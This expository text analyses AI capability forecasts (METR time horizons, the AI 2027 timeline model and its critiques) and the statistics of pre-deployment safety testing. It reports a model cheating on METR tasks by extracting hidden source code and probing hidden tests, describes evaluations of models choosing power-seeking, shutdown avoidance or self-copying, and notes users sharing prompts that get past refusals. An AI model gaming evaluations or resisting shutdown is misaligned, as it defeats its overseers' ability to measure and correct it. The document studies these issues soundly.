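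The logistic fit can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply, so it reaches 50% at a shorter one.

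The horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, which developers could have trained on. Most of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

The task lengths are also estimates, and METR thinks 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best AI models. Correcting for this might shorten those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Even a 60% reduction would put Claude Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, above the forecast of 3.2 hours, so the old trend was probably too slow, though by how much is unclear.

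METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best AI models could do all but a few of its tasks. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that the chart had ended with that model.

The 16-hour limit makes the trend harder to refit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule and leaves out AI models with longer horizons. This excludes unreliable values, but only high ones, so if horizons keep growing, the fitted trend will tend to understate how fast they grow.

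### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three measurements robust.

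These values can't settle which trend is right, because the answer depends on how METR scores cheating. METR's report came out sixteen months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that time, a time horizon of 60 minutes would grow to about 5.1 hours if it doubled every 207 days, or about 44 hours if it doubled every 89 days. If cheating counts as failure, the interval just includes the slower trend's forecast but not the faster one's. If METR discards the cheating attempts, the interval includes only the faster trend's forecast.

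METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one unclear result, but a measurement interpreted using the trend can't then be used to test it.

### Exponential or S-shaped growth

Growth may also slow down. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading AI models, the last released in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that at first looks exponential, grows fastest at its halfway point, the inflection, and then levels off. In their best fit, the inflection fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth had already begun to slow.

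The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the sigmoid because it has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two, and because Ge and colleagues fitted it to horizons in minutes, while METR fitted the exponential to their logarithms. GPT-2's actual horizon was 2 seconds, so a prediction of 2 minutes would be 60 times too long, but measured in minutes the error would be small. The case for the exponential had a similar weakness, since METR's reported R² of 0.98 also measures how well the curve matches the data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were.

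Later results count against their simple sigmoid. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, which theirs puts around June 2025. Leading AI models released around then had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours, so the ceiling would be 3 to 4 hours. METR later measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours on the original suite, though with a very wide confidence interval, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours on the new one.

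A sigmoid with a higher ceiling could still be right. Its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of its ceiling it has reached. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a horizon of 12 hours would still be growing at 98.8% of the original rate, which is too close to exponential growth to distinguish in data this noisy. Because of the noise, the data also can't rule out a curve that grows somewhat faster than an exponential, like the one in the AI 2027 timeline model.

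Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which multiplies one sigmoid for the basic abilities of language models by another for reasoning. This model predicted that the reasoning sigmoid would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. By then METR's suite could no longer measure the best AI models reliably, so the prediction remains untested.

### Missing data on causes

If forecasters knew what made the time horizon longer, they could forecast from that cause instead of choosing a curve by its shape. Training compute is an obvious candidate for the cause because it predicts training loss well. Costa tried to forecast from compute but found too little data, and published an audit of the evidence instead.

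Costa's audit covers 62 AI systems, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. It includes compute estimates for 43 of them and METR horizons for 26, but both for only seven. All 35 systems with openly published parameters have compute estimates, and none has a METR horizon. Most of the closed commercial systems have a horizon but no compute estimate, because companies have largely stopped disclosing compute. A line fitted to the seven systems with both would not show whether compute, better methods or more reasoning time had caused the growth in horizons.

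Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's programme. These 52 share tasks, scoring rules and a fitting method, so a fault in any of these would affect them all, just as a flaw in a shared turbulence model can cause errors in many airflow codes. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose careful documentation made the audit possible, and uses the gaps to list what forecasters should report. Costa conducted the audit alone and chose the systems partly to suit the planned forecast, so the percentages do not describe AI research as a whole.

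### A capability index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, measures ability without using task lengths. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They described each score with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is a sigmoid running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took different tests can still be compared, as long as enough other models took both. On this scale the best AI models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

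Ho and colleagues then ran a backtest. They took the trend up to the start of September 2024, extended it in a straight line, and compared it with the following year's results. The forecast was slightly too low. They knew the outcome in advance, but they deliberately chose a difficult starting date, just before OpenAI released o1-preview and developers began training models to reason at length. Every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model. The trend held fairly well through this major change in training method, although the test covers only one year.

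A small error on this index can be a large error in task length. Ho and colleagues found that an AI model's capability predicts its METR horizon quite well, with an R² of 0.85, through the formula

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

An index forecast that is 0.2 units too low would make the predicted horizon about half as long as it should be. METR's 207-day trend was too low by a factor of nearly four for Claude Opus 4.6, which is only 0.36 units on the index, or about eight months of progress at the average rate. A forecast that is "slightly too low" on the index may therefore be about as far off as one that is "nearly four times too low" in hours.

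The index, which covers a wider set of tests than METR's, also provides some evidence that progress has sped up. The best-fitting line with one bend has the bend in April 2024, when the rate of improvement nearly doubles from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. METR's doubling times have also been shorter since 2024, and the two results together make a real acceleration more likely than either would alone.

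### Reaching month-long tasks

The horizon would reach 167 hours after 3.8 more doublings from 12 hours. That would happen in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, and in April 2028 if it doubles every 207 days. Neither date is a forecast of when AI could do a month of an employee's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check.

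Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. AI models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. That supports using the trend for somewhat messier software work. It doesn't establish that the trend measures progress on work in general, and even within software the rate depends on the test. Over roughly the same period, the doubling time was 143 days on METR's own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Kwa and colleagues attribute part of that difference to how the benchmark's annotators estimated task lengths.

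The longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours, so testing a forecast about month-long tasks would require new tasks more than five times as long. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. If it used 31 month-long tasks, the same number it now has that take eight hours or more, those attempts would take about 20,700 hours of skilled work, or about ten working years, compared with 2,529 hours for the 2025 paper. Without such measurements, anyone forecasting when AI will take over longer projects has to assume how the trend continues.

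## The AI 2027 timeline model: simulating when AI will outperform human coders

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the most widely read attempt to extend METR's trend. It describes, month by month, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading developer early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people later that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy. They later added that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, and that their median dates, by which they gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that point, were somewhat later.

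The story's dates rested partly on a simulation in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". The paper defines this as an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

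### How the simulation works

The simpler of their two methods starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time. Each forecaster then estimates the horizon a superhuman coder would need, measured in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Eli Lifland's central estimate was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half, with an interval from 16 hours to two years.

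The horizon at first doubles every 4.5 months, with an interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that this doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold of about 250 hours takes ten doublings, which is 45 months at a constant pace or 29 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last.

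The simulation then shortens these times, because better AI should speed up the research that produces the next AI. As the horizon approaches the threshold, a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic research rises from about 1.1 towards a median of 8.5 for Lifland or 5.5 for Jurkovic. They assumed that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, and that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. A multiplier of 3 therefore makes overall progress (3 + 1)/2 = 2 times as fast. Finally, the simulation adds about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

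Nobody knows the right value for any of these parameters, so the program draws each one at random from its range, computes an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the date by which arrival occurs in half of the runs. In April 2025, Lifland's median for this method was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

Such random draws show how uncertainty about the inputs affects the result. But most of the input ranges came from the forecasters' own judgement, so the resulting interval reflects their uncertainty rather than the method's past errors. An aircraft engineer also has uncertain inputs, but she can compare the computed drag with a measured value to find the error.

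Lifland gave more weight to the second method, which estimates when AI will match the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, then adds time for each remaining difference between the benchmark and a real job. Lifland allowed 3 months for AI to learn to handle large codebases and 6 months for it to learn to work without automatic feedback. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch allowed 11 and 18 months. All the forecasters used the same model, but FutureSearch's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

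### A curve that becomes infinite

Lifland and Jurkovic described the shrinking doublings in words. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned the description into an equation. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.) If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes a fraction a less time than the last, then n doublings take

t = T₀ × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)^(n−1)] = T₀ × [1 − (1 − a)^n] / a

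Solving this for n and putting the result into H = H₀ × 2^n, where H₀ is the starting horizon, gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − a × t/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, about −6.58 when a is 0.1, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero. The bracket reaches zero at t = T₀/a. With T₀ at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, because infinitely many ever-shorter doublings fit into that time.

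The table compares this curve with constant doubling, before any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

| Months from start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 40 | 118 hours | 240 years |
| 44 | 219 hours | 9 million years |

The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T₀/a, so it does not affect the date when the horizon becomes infinite. The choice of threshold also matters much less than it would if the doubling time were constant. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time, AI would need 28 months to get from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's, but on this curve it needs fewer than 8.

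A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs with a constant doubling time took far longer. So the starting value has some effect on the whole simulation, but very little on the runs with shrinking doubling times, which produce most of the early dates.

Lifland answered that anyone starting from a much shorter horizon should also assign a lower probability to each doubling taking less time than the last, since the arguments for that pattern apply mainly to long tasks. This is a fair reply to the nanosecond test, but it means that a user who changes the starting horizon also has to use judgement to reset that probability.

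### What titotal found in the code

A model that stops at a finite threshold can still use a curve that later reaches an infinite horizon, and titotal accepted that this curve might serve as an approximation over a short period. But he saw little evidence for choosing it over others. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that people find the step from one-month to two-month tasks easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, the step between the longer tasks takes about 63% as long. titotal doubted that this step would also be easier for AI, which learns from examples, because far more worked examples exist for short tasks than for long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic had also cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, but they withdrew the argument after titotal showed that a shrinking delay would make recent progress look faster than it was.

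Past data could not determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted the disputed curve to METR's 11 data points, then fitted a second three-parameter curve that bent upwards more gently, and the two fits were almost equally good. The horizon becomes infinite before 2030 on the first curve, but on the second it has reached a few months by 2030.

He also ran the speed-up formula backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic research only 3% to 30% faster. Six months later Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in that formula. Halfway to a superhuman coder, they had intended a multiplier of

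1 + (1.1 − 1) × √((8.5 − 1)/(1.1 − 1)) = 1.87

but the code computed 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06. The bug shifted the median by about nine months. The intended formula falls towards 1 as it goes back in time, so it would have passed titotal's test. This was a failure of verification, and a comparison with the recent past was enough to expose the symptom.

He also found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had typed in themselves, not the S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores in the write-up. Lifland said the fit had informed those dates. The second finding was that a graph shared as AI 2027's prediction by Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the story, did not come from the simulation. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, rather than the 10% used in the simulation. Alexander and Kokotajlo plotted newly released AI models on that graph and found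 a good match, but this did not test the timeline model. Lifland later compared the graph with actual runs and agreed that it did not represent them.

### Whether a flawed model beats none

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They agreed that more empirical validation would be welcome but said it was not feasible for a model that includes every factor they consider important, since nobody yet has data on how much AI will speed up AI research. Leaving out such a factor also means guessing, because it sets the factor's effect at zero. They called their model the best available and challenged critics to build a better one.

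titotal declined to offer an alternative. He drew six curves, each of which someone could defend by explaining away a few data points, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. He endorsed none of them. He advised people to make plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and objected to anyone making life decisions on the basis of a toy model presented as rigorous research. Defenders of the forecast reply that carrying on as before is a bet too, and that a student or a legislator has to make some assumption about when powerful AI will arrive.

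Each side has a point about a different use of the model. Publishing the equations and code let a stranger find errors that he could not have found in a statement of opinion. That is a good reason to publish a flawed model, but not a reason to trust its dates. The model gives fairly good support to the weak claim that current trends and some plausible assumptions allow a superhuman coder within a few years. It cannot show how probable those assumptions are, because their probabilities are inputs to the model.

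titotal called it crazy to give a no uncertainty. In his next version Lifland added some, and the median moved by only one month. This doesn't make a unimportant. With a at 5%, the curve above reaches Lifland's 10-year threshold after 51 months, and with a at 15% after 28. Drawing values from both sides of 10% can leave the median almost unchanged while making very early and very late dates more likely.

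### Five years later, mostly by arithmetic

That version, dated May 2025, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to February 2029 and for the second from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change added 13 months to the first method's median by allowing for diminishing returns, since each further gain in software tends to need more research than the last.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new simulation first predicts when AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff, then when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments (a skill the group calls research taste), and finally how fast AI will improve itself after that. The first stage still relies on METR's time horizon, but the horizon's growth now depends on computing power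 and research effort rather than directly on the date.

With Lifland's parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the old time-horizon method had. The group attributed roughly two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI-assisted research, due partly to fixing the bug. It attributed one year to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, one to counting the computing power that experiments need, and one to updated parameters. Of that last year, 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old medians implied.

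So most of the shift came from changes to the model, not from developments in AI since April. Random draws of the parameters could not have revealed this possibility, because every draw used the same equations. Still, a date around 2032 was inside the original 80% interval, and Lifland had distrusted the model enough to push its date back to 2030 in his overall forecast in April 2025.

In his self-published book *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) used methods developed for overfitted trading strategies to widen the intervals of several AI forecasts. He had predicted that one interval would widen by a factor of at least 2.3, but it widened by a factor of 1.285, and he reported that his prediction had failed.

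The new model is also harder to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and offers an alternative with 8. It cautions that more complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and more prone to overfitting. Changing only the parameter that sets whether successive doublings get easier could move the date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo reported a smaller effect with his own settings, where replacing the accelerating trend with a constant one delayed that milestone by five years, to 2034.

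The dates then began to move earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend. The three forecasters added two other starting points, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers. They preferred the second, but its data are largely self-reported by the companies and their staff.

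### Grading the story's first year

The AI 2027 story made many specific predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the story, estimated how fast each predicted quantity had moved relative to it. A quantity that took twelve months to reach the level the story predicted for six months would have a pace of 50%. Overall, they estimated progress at about 65% of the story's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

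The percentage depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Combining them by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They used the category figures for the headline because they thought those were more informative, although they made the scenario look worse.

In the AI 2027 story, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates later, not counting any speedup from AI-assisted research.

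The grades are out-of-sample evidence that these forecasters can predict AI trends a year ahead with moderate errors, and few scenario writers test their predictions this way. But the forecasters graded their own predictions, and many of the quantities probably rise and fall together, so there are fewer independent successes than predictions. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is also not clear evidence against the forecasters' own probabilities, because the scenario was faster than their median forecasts from the start.

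The grades are very weak evidence about the part of the forecast that matters most. After twelve months, the disputed curve gives a horizon of 1.9 hours and constant doubling gives 1.6, a gap too small for METR's measurements to detect. The two curves differ enormously in the third year, but a first-year grade does not help choose between them. A good grade for 2025 also could not confirm that a horizon of ten years is enough for a superhuman coder, or that such a coder would make algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast, because those assumptions describe systems that did not yet exist.

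The results for time horizons were mixed. The 80% horizons lagged the April medians in 2025, but the 50% horizon grew twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which were released about a year apart. Even the curve with shrinking doubling times implies only about a sevenfold increase over that period, before any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

### The surprise of November 2026

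In November 2026 the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

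All of them now expect that an AI system that makes human researchers unnecessary will arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at 50%.

When an event seems to have happened despite a stated probability under 4%, the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.6 times. The lower figure would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues suggested several reasons why their model might have been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

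They then reused the model by discarding every simulated future that did not match the 1.7 figure. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 made the date later. This filtering fits the model to the data but does not validate it, because the remaining runs use the same equations and come from the edge of a distribution that had given the observed result a low probability. Several simpler extrapolations, which do not include further acceleration from AI, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They don't depend on the full simulation, but they assume that very recent trends will last.

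Other evidence from the same period suggests slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their staff actually give to AI. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work.

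METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, but Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not published comparable figures. The two findings are also about different things. A company's research could speed up a good deal because AI does thousands of short tasks well, even if it still fails at most long ones. But the AI 2027 model assumed that research would be automated through growth in the time horizon, so if Naam is right about real tasks, an acceleration would not show that the model had the mechanism right. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at below 50%, "but not so far under". He thought many people were now correcting for evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

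### Forecasts that developers read

Moore's law shows how a technology forecast can become a plan. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. By the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers were writing joint roadmaps that set out what each part of the industry had to deliver, and by when, to keep up with the forecast. A company that made lenses for printing chips had to be ready on time because it expected everyone else to be.

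The long success of Moore's law is therefore partly evidence of coordination, and a forecaster can't treat it as a purely physical regularity. Sustaining the trend took growing research effort as well as belief in it. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry kept up the pace by spending more, until physical limits and cost made the schedule too hard to keep.

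Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about technology, similarly objected that presenting a frightening outcome as an accurate prediction, as she thought AI 2027 did, makes it look unavoidable and so helps to bring it about. Developers have a reason to hurry if they believe that a rival will automate research in 2027, and investors have a reason to fund them. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the story was "not a recommendation or exhortation", but a forecast can affect its readers this way whatever its writers intended.

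The forecast could also slow development, since alarmed readers may press governments or companies to slow down, which would make its predicted dates too early. A crop forecaster who knows how strongly farmers react can publish a price that still comes true. For AI forecasts, nobody has measured how strongly readers react, and it isn't clear whether the net effect speeds up development or slows it. Huang's mechanism is plausible, and the audience is large enough for it to matter, since almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first weeks and its authors gave a talk at OpenAI. But heavy investment in AI began well before April 2025, so it would be hard to show how much one forecast added to it.

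Lifland and Jurkovic dealt with part of this by making their forecast conditional on there being no "government or self-imposed slowdown", war, pandemic or serious disruption to supply chains. The condition about self-imposed slowdowns started to matter in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September that it would pause training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

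If no superhuman researcher exists at the end of 2027, the forecasters could say that the pauses violated the forecast's condition, and critics could say that the model was wrong. Climate scientists can tell these explanations apart when they check old projections because they have measured how much the forcing grew. An AI forecaster would need comparable figures for the computing power and research time lost to each pause, but companies publish little of this data. The forecasters could make the test fairer by stating beforehand what counts as a slowdown and how much each month of slowdown delays the predicted date. They could then attribute at most two weeks of delay to a two-week pause at one company, and less if its rivals kept working.

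This matters more for the November forecast than for the first one, because Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies follow that advice, the superhuman researcher will probably not arrive in 2027, and nobody will learn whether it would have arrived without the pause.

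## Pre-deployment safety tests: predicting how an AI system will behave in use

Before releasing a model, a developer gives it a set of prompts (the questions or instructions a user might type) and practice tasks, and counts how often it does something harmful, such as explaining how to make a poison or deleting files without permission. The count describes only the test, so a developer who releases the model because of a good result is predicting that it will behave in millions of later uses as it did in a sample of perhaps a few thousand. Users start testing that prediction on the day the model comes out, whereas a forecast of when AI will automate research may take years to check.

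### No failures in 10,000 trials

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)^n

The chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials falls to 5% when the failure rate p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call that value the 95% upper bound, because a model with any higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For a test of n trials with no failures, the bound is about 3/n.

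Over 10 million uses, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 3,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish between these cases. A model that fails once in a million uses would pass this test 99% of the time and then fail about ten times in 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

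Whether 3 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the harm. A company might accept 3,000 rude replies, but not 3,000 sets of usable instructions for a biological weapon.

The bound also assumes independent trials, but safety tests often repeat the same scenarios. A developer who runs 100 scenarios 100 times each has 10,000 results. If the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, those results provide little more information than 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%.

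### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors, where the accepted probability of failure can be as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A program that meets this standard would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so engineers would need about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

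Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which testers repair each bug as it appears, record how the failure rate falls and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Even that estimate depends on the trend holding far outside the tested range.

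Littlewood reached a similar conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calling the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

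AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers, because a chat model can answer thousands of prompts at once and doesn't need an hour of testing for each hour of use. Running 30 million short trials is feasible for a company whose models already answer far more prompts than that. But someone also has to judge the answers. At a minute each, this would take people 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, so developers often use a second AI model as the grader. If the grader raises a false alarm on one answer in 10,000, people have a manageable 3,000 false alarms to check. Missed failures are a worse problem, because nobody checks the answers the grader passes.

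### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to learn more from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. An ordinary test records only one answer to each prompt and will probably miss the one time it complies.

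The more prompts people write, the worse the worst of them is likely to be. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, suggested to the team that this would happen in a regular way:

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and c and k are fitted constants. The method ranks the tested prompts by elicitation probability, fits the constants to the ten highest, and extends the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

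In a made-up example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.03%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.8%. This tenfold increase in n halves −ln Q from 8 to 4. Continuing this pattern gives values of 2 and 1, so one prompt in 10,000 should produce a harmful answer at least 14% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 37% of the time. A developer who had tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen no harmful answers.

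To test the method, the team chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances and had an AI model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each. Using four Anthropic models, they made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because it is quick to compute.

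The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts rather than only the worst ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

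Jones and colleagues then applied the method to harmful choices by the model itself. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a role such as sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. On questions where the model had not favoured the bad option under any of the tested system prompts, the method's error was 14 points and the baseline's was 18. The method's advantage was therefore much smaller on the questions for which a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

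Risk can build up across many prompts even when each one is unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The method can also forecast this total risk from 1,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

These are good results for a first attempt, but even the largest simulated deployment was only 5,000 times the size of the smallest test. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The team suggests that forecasting for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart, but a line fitted to ten points depends a good deal on which prompts were sampled. The test prompts were also guaranteed to resemble the later ones because the same AI model wrote both from the same instructions,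 whereas developers have no guarantee that their test prompts will resemble what the public writes.

### Users, tools and longer tasks

People who want a harmful answer adapt to the model by rephrasing requests it refuses, and they can post a successful prompt online. If only one prompt in a million works, a random sample of 10,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it. But once someone posts it, 50,000 people may copy it within a week. The failure rate then rises although the model is the same, much as Lucas's fitted relation failed when people changed their expectations.

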